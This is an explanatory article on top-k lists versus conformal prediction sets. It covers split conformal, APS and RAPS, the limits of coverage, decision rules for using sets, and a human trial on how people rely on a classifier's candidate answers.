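# Top-k lists and variable-size prediction sets: how people rely on a model's candidate answers

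## Two ways to build a set of candidate answers

A classifier is a computer model that assigns a case, such as a photograph, a sentence or a patient's record, to one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers display only their top answer. Some display a prediction set, which contains several candidate answers from which a person picks one. A set with the same number of candidates, k, for every case is called a top-k list. Other sets vary in size with the model's uncertainty. The best-known way to build these is conformal prediction, a statistical method that goes back to work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s. Both kinds of set sometimes lack the right answer, so the person has to judge when to look beyond the set.

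In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) showed paid participants a model's candidate answers. In one example, participants saw the Reddit comment "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you" and had to choose the most fitting of ten labels, which included gratitude, annoyance and neutral. They also saw three candidates from a text classifier (admiration, approval and optimism) and a 92% probability that one of the three was correct. The correct answer was optimism. Participants weren't told which candidate the model ranked first, and they could choose any of the ten labels. Another comment might have come with only one candidate. A separate group saw three candidates for every comment, regardless of difficulty.

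### Top-k lists and coverage

For every case, a classifier gives each label a model score, a number between 0 and 1 (in a neural network, the softmax output), and the scores of all labels add up to 1. The way a network computes these probability-like scores does not ensure that labels with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, as Hullman, Wu and colleagues explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025).

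To build a top-k list, the designer sorts the labels by model score and keeps the first k. Users most need to know the list's coverage, the share of cases in which it contains the right answer. The designer usually picks k first and then measures the coverage on labelled cases not used in training. Cresswell and colleagues did this for lists of three with 1,180 Reddit comments. The right label was missing from 8.5% of the lists, so the participants' screens showed a coverage of 92%, rounded from 91.5%. The figure shown to users is the stated coverage. The realised coverage, which is the coverage on the new cases, can be higher or lower.

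A fixed-length list doesn't show how difficult a case is. A top-3 list has three answers whether the model's scores are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 or 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, although a person would want to treat the two lists very differently.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction starts from the other end. The designer chooses the coverage, and the procedure determines how many candidates each case receives. Its most common form is split conformal prediction, which splits some labelled data off from the training data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that comes down to four steps:

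1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model never saw in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each calibration case a conformal score, which is high when the model did badly on it. The simplest choice is 1 minus the model score of the right answer.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate, α. Sort the n conformal scores from low to high and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. In statistical terms this is the quantile at level ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/n. It becomes the threshold.
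4. For a new case, work out the conformal score that each label would have if it were the right answer. The prediction set consists of every label whose conformal score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose a classifier chooses among three labels, and nine calibration cases have conformal scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. The designer wants 80% coverage, so α is 0.2. The threshold is the score at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.60. A label enters the set if 1 minus its model score is at most 0.60, which means a model score of at least 0.40. A new case with model scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 gets a set with one candidate, a singleton. A case with scores of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 gets two candidates. A case with scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 gets an empty set, because no label reaches 0.40.

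This rule produces 80% coverage if the new case is of the same kind as the nine old ones. The nine sorted scores leave ten gaps into which the new case's conformal score can fall: one below the lowest, eight in between, and one above the highest. Each gap is then equally likely, leaving ties aside. Eight of them lie below the eighth score, so the new case's right answer has an 80% chance of meeting the threshold and being in the set. The n + 1 in the formula comes from counting the new case along with the old ones.

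"Of the same kind" means that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so shuffling them together would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The argument requires no other assumption, so it holds even if the model is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even pure noise would serve as a conformal score. The sets would then be random samples of labels, large enough to include the right one at the promised rate but useless in practice.

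Exchangeability can easily fail in practice, and the stated coverage is then no longer guaranteed. It fails for out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike those used to train and calibrate the model. Cresswell and colleagues note that it also fails when experimenters select their test images by hand.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples that the designer might have drawn, so the realised coverage for any one sample may be somewhat above or below the target. Realised coverage follows a beta distribution. With nine calibration cases and a target of 80%, about 7% of samples would give a realised coverage under 60%. With 1,000 cases and a target of 90%, Angelopoulos and Bates find that realised coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and they consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes. If the target is 95% and there are only nine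 cases, the procedure needs a tenth score, which does not exist, so it has to return every label.

### Empty sets and adaptive scores

The empty set in the example arose on the case with the flattest scores, where the model was least confident. A person who has learned that small sets mean confidence would wrongly take it as a sign of high confidence.

Empty sets are a by-product of how the simple conformal score keeps the average set small. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, prove that if the model scores were the true probabilities, a single cut-off on them would give the smallest average set size for a given coverage. When three labels are equally likely, each has only a one-in-three chance of being right. Candidates in other cases may be more likely to be right, so the cut-off can include those and leave this set empty.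 Sadinle and colleagues suggest either adding the top answer of an ordinary classifier to every empty set or gradually lowering the cut-offs until no set is empty.

Requiring more coverage also helps. At 90%, the threshold in the example moves to the ninth score, 0.85, so the cut-off on the model score drops to 0.15. The three new cases then get one, two and three candidates, as one would hope.

However, that result depends on the numbers. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, trace the problem to using the same cut-off for easy and hard cases, and show that it can persist even if the model has learned the correct probabilities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, found the same problem on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with a thousand possible labels.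 They sorted the photographs by difficulty, meaning the rank that the classifier gave to the right label. With the simple score and a target of 90%, sets averaged 1.5 labels where the right label ranked first, 3.0 where it ranked fourth to sixth, and only 2.4 where it ranked below 100th. None of the sets in that hardest group contained the right label. Set size was a poor guide to difficulty here, although overall coverage met the target.

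In Adaptive Prediction Sets (APS), Romano and colleagues replaced the conformal score with a running total. A label's score is the sum of the model scores from the top-ranked label down to and including that label. Calibration proceeds as before. In the version that Angelopoulos and Bates teach, the set for a new case includes every label from the top of the ranking down to the one that brings the total to or above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, model scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 produce a set of one label. Scores of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 produce a set of two (totaling 0.87), and scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 produce a set of all three. A flat distribution now yields a long list, and no set is ever empty.

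The original APS can still return empty sets, because it sometimes drops the last label at random to hit the target coverage exactly. Romano and colleagues give the example of true probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with a target of 50%, where the set is empty one time in six. Empty sets are most likely when the top label's probability alone is far above the target. An empty set therefore suggests a confident model if it comes from randomised APS, but an uncertain one if it comes from the simple score. Readers can't tell which applies without knowing how the set was built.

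APS, however, can produce large sets. With a thousand labels, most have tiny model scores whose order is largely chance. If the right answer is sometimes deep in that tail, the threshold has to rise until the sets extend far down the ranking. For ResNet-152, a widely used network, Angelopoulos and colleagues report an average of 10.4 labels per set with APS at 90% coverage, against 1.76 with the simple score. To shrink the sets, they propose Regularized Adaptive Prediction Sets (RAPS), which adds a fixed penalty to the running total for every rank beyond a chosen point. Unlikely labels are then included only at a much higher threshold, and the average falls to 2.09. The Reddit experiment used RAPS to build its variable-size sets.

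A stronger penalty keeps RAPS sets shorter but makes their size less informative about how hard a photograph is. On ImageNet, sets grew from 2.5 labels on the easiest photographs to 19.1 on the hardest with a light penalty, but only from 2.0 to 4.7 with the heaviest penalty.

Some theory supports reading set size as a measure of uncertainty. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, prove that when a model receives additional information about its cases, the drop in average set size approximately measures the value of that information, up to terms for model error and calibration error. The theorem is about averages, and for a single case they too describe size as a heuristic measure of uncertainty.

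### Fixed lists can be calibrated as well

Top-k lists are usually uncalibrated in practice, but they don't have to be. Writers often contrast them with conformal prediction, which they describe as the calibrated method. Kasa, Lowe and Taylor (2026), in *Using Set Learning to Improve Set-Valued Classifiers on Long-tailed Data*, call top-k lists "uncalibrated" because nobody fits a threshold to held-out data.

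A top-k list can be calibrated by using the rank of the right answer as the conformal score. Suppose that in the nine calibration cases above, the right answer ranked first seven times, second once and third once. The eighth-lowest rank is 2, so a top-2 list has at least 80% coverage, by the same argument about gaps. The only difference from the earlier sets is that all three new cases receive two candidates. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this procedure as a baseline. For ResNet-152 and 90% coverage, it gives lists of two or three labels, with the length chosen at random in a proportion that meets the target exactly. The average length is 2.64. They also prove that when RAPS has a heavy penalty, each of its sets lies inside the calibrated top-k list for the same case and so is never larger.

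Sets can also vary in size without having a coverage target. Kasa and colleagues, for example, describe average-k sets, for which the designer fits a cut-off on the model score so that sets contain k candidates on average.

The difference that matters for a person's reliance is whether the set's size is fixed or varies. To isolate this difference, Cresswell and colleagues measured the coverage of the top-3 lists on the calibration cases, then set α for the conformal sets to match. If they had compared a 95% conformal set with a top-3 list of unknown coverage, any difference in people's behaviour could have come from the coverage alone.

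### Coverage is an average over cases

A model's prediction sets can have 90% coverage overall but be much less reliable in some cases than in others. Suppose that 70% of the sets are singletons, which contain the right answer 99% of the time, and that the other 30% are large sets, which contain it 69% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 69% = 90%. A person who trusts every set equally, at 90%, relies too little on the singletons and far too much on the large sets.

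Real sets show this imbalance, and its direction depends on the method. In the ImageNet tests of Angelopoulos and colleagues, again with a target of 90%, RAPS sets built with a fairly strong penalty contained the right answer for 93% of photographs when they held two or three labels and 71% when they held seven to ten. With APS, coverage was instead lower for small sets, at 88% for those with at most one label and 97% for those with more than a hundred. Size alone therefore doesn't show whether a large set is more or less likely than a small one to contain the right answer. A designer can find out by measuring coverage separately for each size on labelled cases, but users seldom receive those figures.

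A person facing a decision would like case-level coverage, meaning a 90% chance that the set contains the right answer for this photograph or this patient. A method that guaranteed this for every case, without assumptions about the data, would have to return sets too large to be useful. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives this known result from classical statistics. Designers can instead ask for the target coverage within named groups or within each class, but this takes more calibration data.

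Uneven coverage can also reinforce itself. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) gives the example of Pl@ntNet, a phone app that identifies plants from photographs. When a rare species resembles a common one, the classifier gives the rare species a low score each time, so it never enters a set. Users who simply confirm one of the suggestions then add more photographs under the common species' name, which increases the imbalance in the data.

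The Reddit screen showed a 92% probability that the answer was one of the three suggestions, which is easy to read as the probability for that particular comment. The figure was accurate across all the comments, but it could have been too high or too low for the one on the screen. Professionals make the same mistake. Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that present conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, and compare this to the common misreading of 95% confidence intervals.

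### What it means to rely on a set

Most research on reliance deals with a single piece of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such experiments and gives the usual definitions of over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). These definitions need a slight extension for prediction sets, because a person can accept the set and still choose the wrong candidate from it. In each case, it matters whether the right answer was in the set and whether the person answered from the set.

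| | Person answers from the set | Person answers from outside the set |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer in the set** | Good reliance if the person picks the right candidate; over-reliance if the person takes a wrong one because it was there | Under-reliance; the answer is certain to be wrong |
| **Right answer not in the set** | Over-reliance; the answer is certain to be wrong | Good reliance, though the person may still pick a wrong label |

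The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the final answer comes from the set (the left-hand column of the table). It is easy to measure, but comparing it with coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, can mislead. If both rates are 90%, people seem to rely on the sets as much as they should.

A match between adoption rate and coverage is weak evidence that people leave the set at the right times. In 100 cases with 90% coverage, two people could both have a 90% adoption rate. One might leave the set in exactly the ten cases where the right answer is missing, while the other leaves it in ten cases where the right answer is there and stays with it in all ten where it is missing. Someone who left one set in ten at random would fall in between, wrongly leaving about nine sets and wrongly staying with about nine.

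In the table, the adoption rate minus coverage equals the share of cases in the lower left cell minus the share in the upper right cell. Comparing the two rates therefore gives only the difference between the two kinds of error. If the adoption rate is above the realised coverage, some over-reliance must have occurred. If the two rates are equal, the two kinds of error are equally common, but each could occur in no cases or in ten of every hundred.

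Raees and Papangelis raise the same objection to the agreement rates reported in eight of their 22 experiments. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds the distinction into its definitions. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and it separately counts the losses from following too often or too seldom and the losses from failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

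It is also hard to establish that somebody picked a wrong candidate "because it was there", since they may have had the same answer in mind before they saw the set. To check this, experimenters have to collect an answer before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did at least in part. In the Reddit task, participants saw the set from the start, so the records don't show whether the set caused a wrong answer or the participant would have given it anyway.

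The upper left cell is also where the size of a set matters most directly. If a set contains only the right answer, a person who answers from it will be correct. If it contains two other candidates as well, the person still has to choose, so how they choose affects whether they are correct.

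## How a person gets from a set to one answer

When a set contains several candidates, the person has to choose one, and two sensible people can choose differently. Hullman and colleagues use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to formalise several rules a person might follow.

A case with three possible answers can illustrate all of them. Before seeing the set, a person gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. The model then displays the set {B, C} with a stated coverage of 95%, which leaves out A, the answer the person thought most likely.

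### From old beliefs to new ones

An ideal Bayesian knows how often the model shows each set when a given answer is right. This person multiplies each answer's earlier probability by how often the model shows this exact set when that answer is right, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model shows {B, C} in 2% of the cases where A is right, 20% of those where B is right and 60% of those where C is right. The new probabilities are 0.057 for A, 0.377 for B and 0.566 for C. The ideal Bayesian therefore answers C, even though it had the lowest probability before the model showed the set.

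For this calculation, the person needs to know how often each particular set appears with each correct answer, not the stated coverage. Hardly anyone has these frequencies, and ten labels already allow 1,023 different non-empty sets. The frequencies also have to come from cases that look the same to the person as this one. If the person and the model tend to misread the same photographs, the set adds less information than it seems to.

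Someone who knows only that a set has 95% coverage might use it to check a prior guess. This person assigns 95% probability to the set and 5% to everything outside it, and keeps the old proportions within each part. Suppose the person first favored A and thought B was twice as likely as C, and the set contains only B and C. B now gets 0.633, C gets 0.317 and A gets 0.05, so the person switches from A to B.

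Hullman and colleagues point out that this rule mistakenly treats an average over many sets as the probability for this one. A ends up at 5% whatever the person thought before. Somebody who had given A only a 1% chance would raise that to 5%, and so would be less sure after seeing a set that supported their view.

The checking rule also makes it almost impossible to choose an answer outside a small set. No outside answer can have a probability above 5%, while the best candidate in a set of n has at least 95%/n, so an outside answer can win only if the set has more than 19 candidates. With 19 or fewer, the adoption rate is 100% and the person over-relies every time the right answer is missing. The ideal Bayesian can still choose an outside answer. With the frequencies above, and B still twice as likely as C, they would stay with A if they started out more than 91% sure of it.

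A simpler rule is to split belief equally among the answers in the set, so B and C get 0.5 each and A gets nothing. A person who follows this rule also never chooses an answer outside the set, and ignores everything they knew about the case beforehand.

The last of these people has limited attention. In what economists call "rational inattention", a person gathers information only as long as it is worth the effort. A set can save effort by narrowing the search. Suppose a correct answer earns 20 cents. If the set has 95% coverage, looking outside it can add at most 5% of 20 cents on average, which is one cent. If the extra effort isn't worth one cent to the person, it makes sense to stop at the set, even though the answer will then be wrong in at least one case out of twenty. This is over-reliance by the definitions used here, but it is reasonable unless the person applies the 95% figure to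 sets that miss far more often. The RAPS sets of seven to ten labels contained the right answer only 71% of the time, so searching outside them could be worth almost six cents.

### The cautious rule

A person often has to act on the answer as well as name it, and some mistakes do more harm than others. A cautious person considers the worst loss each action could bring if the right answer is in the set, and picks the action whose worst loss is smallest.

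Suppose A, B and C are diagnoses and a doctor has four options, with these losses:

| Action | Loss if A | Loss if B | Loss if C | Average loss under the checking rule's beliefs | Worst loss within {B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for B | 100 | 0 | 60 | **24** | 60 |
| Treat for C | 100 | 60 | 0 | 43 | 60 |
| Treat for both | 500 | 25 | 25 | 48.75 | **25** |
| Run more tests first | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

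A doctor who forms beliefs by the checking rule and wants the lowest average loss treats for B. The cautious doctor treats for both. The ideal Bayesian, who thinks C is more likely, treats for C and has an average loss of about 28.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that the cautious rule is best for a decision maker who wants a particular kind of guarantee. For each case, this person sets a floor, which is the worst result the chosen action should produce. If the tolerable error rate is 5%, the floors must hold in at least 95% of cases, and they should be as high as possible on average. In finance, such a floor is known as value at risk. In the example, the cautious doctor can set the floor at a loss of 25.

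The cautious rule gives the best average floor under the least favourable data that the coverage guarantee allows. The proof requires an error rate below 50%. It also assumes that the person's only information about the right answer is the set and its average coverage. This assumption doesn't hold for the doctor in the example, who had a view before the set appeared. The theorem therefore applies better to an automated system than to an expert who has examined the patient.

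A second, more general theorem shows that even someone who knew the full distribution of the data could do no better at this goal than to apply the cautious rule to well-designed sets. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, reach a similar result in econometrics, that a worst-case choice over some confidence set can match or improve on any decision that comes with a limit on its loss that probably holds. However, the sets in Kiyani and colleagues' theorem are built around the user's own losses. A designer generally can't get them with a cut-off on a single score, which is what the methods in the previous section use.

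The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 5% of cases, so treating for both would still be the cautious choice if the loss under A were five million instead of 500. In *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, Wang and Dobriban (2026) study a person who wants a low average loss instead of a floor. They find that this person should score each action by its worst loss inside the set. If its worst loss outside the set is larger, the person should add the difference multiplied by the error rate. Treating for both scores 25 + 0.05 × 475 = 48.75, treating for B or C alone scores 62, and running more tests scores 30, so the doctor should run more tests. The derivation assumes at least 95% coverage for every case, which real sets can't guarantee, but Wang and Dobriban also report fewer critical mistakes in tests with ordinary conformal sets.

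The floor is also guaranteed only on average across all the actions a person takes. Suppose a doctor treats for both in a tenth of cases. If the floor holds in only 60% of those cases but 99% of the others, it still holds in 95% overall. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) object in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* that averaging with safer actions can make risky ones look safe. They calibrate the sets so that coverage reaches the target among the cases leading to each action.

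Cautious choice also works badly when the sets are wide. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) tested it on a language model that tutors in mathematics, with no people choosing. For each student, the program had 32 possible replies and a conformal set of teaching strategies that might be suitable. A separate model scored the teaching at 0.892 when the program picked the reply with the best average usefulness across strategies, 0.858 when it took a reply at random from the model, and 0.809 when it used the cautious rule. On average, the sets contained about three quarters of all strategies, and more than half of the sets included poor ones, such as giving a generic answer or telling the student the solution. The cautious rule then chose replies to suit the poor strategies. Daheim and Gurevych also had three other language models write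 peer reviews, where the cautious rule mostly beat random choice but usually scored below the averaging rule.

If all wrong answers are equally bad, as in most labelling tasks, the cautious rule doesn't help a person choose. Once a set has two candidates, any answer might be wrong, so every label has the same worst-case loss. The rule is much more useful for choosing an action than for naming what is in a photograph.

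### Why smaller sets help people who ignore size

A person can benefit from variable-size sets without noticing that a set's size carries information. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, the work behind the plant example above, simulates two extreme kinds of user who illustrate this. One guesses at random within the set, and the other always recognises the right answer when it is there.

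With a top-3 list and 95% coverage, the random guesser is right 95%/3 = 31.7% of the time. Now suppose that the sets have one candidate in 60% of cases, two in 25% and five in 15%, with 95% coverage at each size. The guesser is right in

0.95 × (0.60/1 + 0.25/2 + 0.15/5) = 71.7%

of cases. The perfect recogniser scores 95% either way.

Part of the guesser's gain comes from seeing fewer candidates, since these sets have 1.85 on average. But variation helps even if the average stays at three. If 60% of sets have one candidate and 40% have six, the guesser is right 63.3% of the time, twice as often as with the fixed list. A guesser gains more from a list that shrinks from three to one than they lose from one that grows from three to six. (Mathematically, the average of 1/size is never below 1 divided by the average size.)

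Equal coverage at each set size is a simplification, but it has little effect on the guesser's accuracy here. If the singletons in the first example had 92% coverage and the larger sets 99.5%, overall coverage would still be 95% and the guesser would be right 70.6% of the time.

Most people are probably somewhere between the two extremes. In the first example, someone who recognises the right answer half the time and otherwise guesses would score 63.3% with the top-3 list and 83.4% with the variable sets. The advantage of the variable sets shrinks as the person becomes more expert. If someone always recognises the right answer, only coverage matters, so a longer list with higher coverage would be better, apart from the extra effort of reading it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* leaves that effort out of its simulation.

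If people are more accurate with variable sets than with fixed lists, they may have learned to trust small sets more than large ones, or they may have had fewer wrong candidates to choose from. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers also need to measure whether people choose answers outside the set more readily when it is large, and whether they do so when the right answer is missing from it.

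### Sets or probabilities?

A person who guesses at random from a set would often do better seeing only the model's top answer. If that answer is right 75% of the time, accepting it every time beats guessing within either kind of set. But a plain set doesn't show which candidate the model ranks first, or how far ahead it is.

The main theoretical objection to prediction sets is that the same set can come from cases that need different decisions. Suppose a designer includes every label with a model score of at least 0.06. Scores of 0.88 for B, 0.07 for C and 0.05 for A give the set {B, C}, and so do scores of 0.47 for B, 0.48 for C and 0.05 for A. If these scores are accurate probabilities, the doctor in the example should treat for B in the first case, with an average loss of 9.2, and run more tests in the second. The doctor can't tell which case it is from the set alone. Hullman and colleagues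 therefore find no single best way to use a set for someone who wants the best average result.

Forecasts are fully calibrated if, among all the cases that receive a particular list of probabilities, each answer is right as often as its probability indicates. Someone who wants the best average result and has only fully calibrated forecasts to go on can do no better than to act as if they were correct. Kiyani and colleagues accept this, and argue for sets only when a person wants a guaranteed minimum result.

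One reply is that calibrated probabilities are hard to obtain when there are many labels. If every probability is rounded to the nearest tenth, two labels allow 11 different forecasts, but ten labels allow 92,378. A designer needs enough cases of each forecast to check full calibration. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the data needed to calibrate an existing model without making it less accurate grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. A conformal set needs about a thousand calibration cases, regardless of the number of labels.

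That comparison isn't quite fair, because coverage is a much weaker guarantee than full calibration. Weaker forms of calibration also need far fewer cases. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (Bairaktari and Nguyen, 2025) shows that the exponential growth depends on how one measures the error. If small errors spread over many rare forecasts count for less, a designer can calibrate an existing model with a manageable number of cases and lose almost no accuracy.

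Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues themselves study "decision calibration", which only requires forecasts to be right on average across all the cases where they favour the same action. The doctor in the example has four actions, so there are four groups of cases to check instead of tens of thousands of possible forecasts. They prove that acting on forecasts that meet this requirement is the best policy for someone who guards against the worst data the guarantee allows. The designer needs to know which actions people can take and how bad each mistake would be for them. Where both are known, the difficulty of calibration is a weak argument for sets.

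The other reply is that people may know things that the model doesn't. Jessica Hullman (2024), in the blog post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, describes a doctor who uses a neural network to identify a skin condition and who may have information about the patient that isn't in the photograph. A set could remind a hurried doctor of a diagnosis they would otherwise miss and keep them from fixing on the model's top answer. It could also distract them with conditions that don't apply. Hullman was answering the computer scientist Ben Recht, who argues that a single prediction is nearly good enough if doctors can correct a bad decision later.

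Private knowledge weakens the case for acting on calibrated forecasts alone, since they don't take it into account. But it isn't a reason to hide the probabilities from someone who can combine them with what they know. Suppose the model gives B 0.88, C 0.07 and A 0.05, and the doctor knows something about the patient that is 20 times as likely under C as under either of the others. If that information is independent of what the model saw, C now has a probability of 60%. A doctor who saw only the set {B, C} and gave both candidates equal weight would put C at about 95%, which is far too confident. Anyone who has the probabilities can also still work out the set from them. So the second reply works only if real people handle a short list better than a column of numbers.

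## Lists of three against variable sets in three everyday tasks

Cresswell and colleagues compared fixed lists with variable sets in a trial on members of the public. The Reddit comment with three suggestions comes from this trial. They recruited 450 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and randomly assigned each person to one of three tasks and one of three kinds of help: none, a top-3 list or a conformal set. Each of the nine combinations had 50 people.

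They also preregistered the trial, filing their hypotheses and main analyses in advance so that they couldn't later pick whichever comparison came out well. They departed from the plan twice. While preparing the materials, they found that many of the tweets they had planned to use weren't in English, so they used sentences from Wikipedia instead. They also replaced the planned analysis of variance with Welch's t-test, a simpler way to compare two averages. Neither change gives much reason to doubt the main result.

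### What participants saw

Participants did three tasks that required no specialist knowledge. In the first, they identified household objects in photographs from ObjectNet, a collection that deliberately shows things from awkward angles. They saw each photograph for 0.22 seconds and then chose among 20 labels, such as bandage, bottle opener and trash bin. In the second task, they chose which of ten emotions best fit a Reddit comment. In the third, they read a Wikipedia sentence with one name highlighted and chose which of 20 kinds of thing the name referred to, such as a politician, a sports league or a body of water.

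Everyone practised on 20 cases, then answered 100 test cases in the object task or 50 in the other tasks. They had no time limit and earned a small bonus for correct answers. Both groups with help saw the same stated coverage beside their suggestions, but not the model's scores or its ranking of the candidates.

| | Objects | Emotions | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels to choose from | 20 | 10 | 20 |
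| Stated coverage | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Average size of conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Accuracy of the model's top answer | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |

The screen showed the correct answer after each response, during both practice and the test, so participants could learn from experience how much to trust the sets. Over 70 comments, a participant given conformal sets would have seen about six that lacked the correct answer. Most people don't get feedback this quickly at work, so they may judge sets less well there than in this trial.

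### Accuracy and speed

People answered correctly more often with conformal sets than with top-3 lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, average accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists.

The table below gives a p-value and Cohen's d for each comparison. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the kind of help made no difference. Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If d is 0.5, an average member of the better group outscores about 69% of the other group.

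| Comparison of accuracy | Objects | Emotions | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 list over no help | p = 0.1, d = 0.3 | p < 0.001, d = 0.8 | p = 0.003, d = 0.6 |
| Conformal set over no help | p < 0.001, d = 0.8 | p < 0.001, d = 1.0 | p < 0.001, d = 1.0 |
| Conformal set over top-3 list | p = 0.01, d = 0.5 | p = 0.02, d = 0.4 | p < 0.001, d = 0.7 |

Cresswell and colleagues tested only for differences in the direction they expected, which halves the p-values. Doubling them still leaves all three comparisons between conformal sets and top-3 lists below the usual threshold of 0.05, though the emotions task is close to it at 0.04. The three results together are more convincing than any one alone. If the kind of set made no difference, three independent tests would all give p-values of 0.02 or less about once in 125,000 repetitions.

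The advantage is therefore probably real, and Cresswell and colleagues describe it as medium-sized. The evidence that top-3 lists helped at all on objects is weak.

People with conformal sets were the fastest on average for objects and named entities, but people without help were the fastest for emotions. The difference was clear only for named entities, where people with conformal sets were faster than those with top-3 lists and those without help (d = 0.9 in each case). A set can save time by narrowing the search, but it also takes time to read.

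### The model's top answer did better on two tasks

All three groups, including the people who had no help, were more accurate than the model's top answer on objects, but less accurate on emotions and named entities. On emotions, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than people with conformal sets. If only accuracy mattered, it would have been better to let the model label the comments by itself.

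Part of the model's lead on emotions may come from how the task defines a right answer. The right emotion for a comment is the one the dataset's annotators chose, and the model had trained on thousands of their choices, while participants had seen a few examples and 20 practice comments. Someone who reads "Hope everything's OK for you" as approval instead of optimism may be disagreeing with the annotators more than misreading the comment.

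Participants couldn't simply follow the model's top answer, because they didn't know which candidate it was unless their set contained only one. Those with top-3 lists never knew, although lists in everyday use commonly put the best candidate first. The trial therefore compared conformal sets with unusually uninformative top-3 lists. A ranked list would have let people choose the top answer whenever they had no opinion of their own, which might have reduced or even reversed the advantage of conformal sets. The trial also had no group that saw only the top answer.

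### Larger sets and a weaker model

Cresswell and colleagues recruited another 150 people for two follow-up experiments, which they hadn't preregistered. The first used the same emotion model but a less well-tuned version of RAPS, the method that built the conformal sets. With the same target coverage, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 candidates, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The standard errors suggest that both this drop and the 1.5 points by which the larger sets still beat the top-3 lists could easily be due to chance.

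At any given set size, people were about as accurate as in the main trial. Overall accuracy dropped because the larger version produced fewer singletons, which people handled most accurately.

The second follow-up used a weaker model for the objects, whose top answer was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. Stated coverage fell to about 80% for both kinds of set. People with conformal sets benefited far more from the better model than people with top-3 lists did, although coverage rose by a similar amount for both. With the better model, many conformal sets shrank to a single candidate, while the top-3 lists still had three regardless of the model's confidence.

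### Did people trust the top-3 lists too much?

People could always answer from outside the set. Cresswell and colleagues calculated how often they did, and found that the adoption rate for conformal sets was close to the stated coverage, while reliance on top-3 lists was "higher than expected". They suggest that varying the size of a set may better communicate when people can trust it. This is the source of the claim that people over-trust fixed lists but trust variable sets about as much as is warranted.

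Cresswell and colleagues didn't include the comparison in the preregistered plan or test it for statistical significance. The table shows their adoption rates beside the coverage each kind of set achieved on the test data.

| | Objects | Emotions | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated coverage, both kinds | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Top-3 lists: adoption rate | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Top-3 lists: realised coverage | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
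| Conformal sets: adoption rate | 95% | 92% | 99% |
| Conformal sets: realised coverage | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |

The two adoption rates are identical for named entities, so the claim depends on the other two tasks. For emotions, people adopted the top-3 lists in 94% of cases, and the lists contained the right answer in 94.4%. Adoption was therefore two points above the coverage stated on the screen, but not above the actual coverage.

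For objects, the remaining task, adoption exceeded realised coverage by 2.0 points for top-3 lists and 0.9 points for conformal sets. Because the published adoption rates are whole numbers, the true difference between these two figures could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two points. Testing the difference properly would also require data on individual participants, since each person gave 100 answers and some may have relied on the lists much more than others.

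Even a real difference wouldn't have to come from trust, because a longer list contains more of the answers that people would have given anyway. Unaided participants identified more than 83% of the objects, and 95% of the top-3 lists contained the right answer, so at least 78% of the unaided answers would have matched a candidate on the list. Participants' mistakes would sometimes have matched one too, and more often with three candidates than with one or two. Top-3 lists would therefore tend to have a higher adoption rate even if everyone ignored the suggestions. Researchers could measure this effect by checking how often the unaided group's answers fell inside the sets that the model would have shown.

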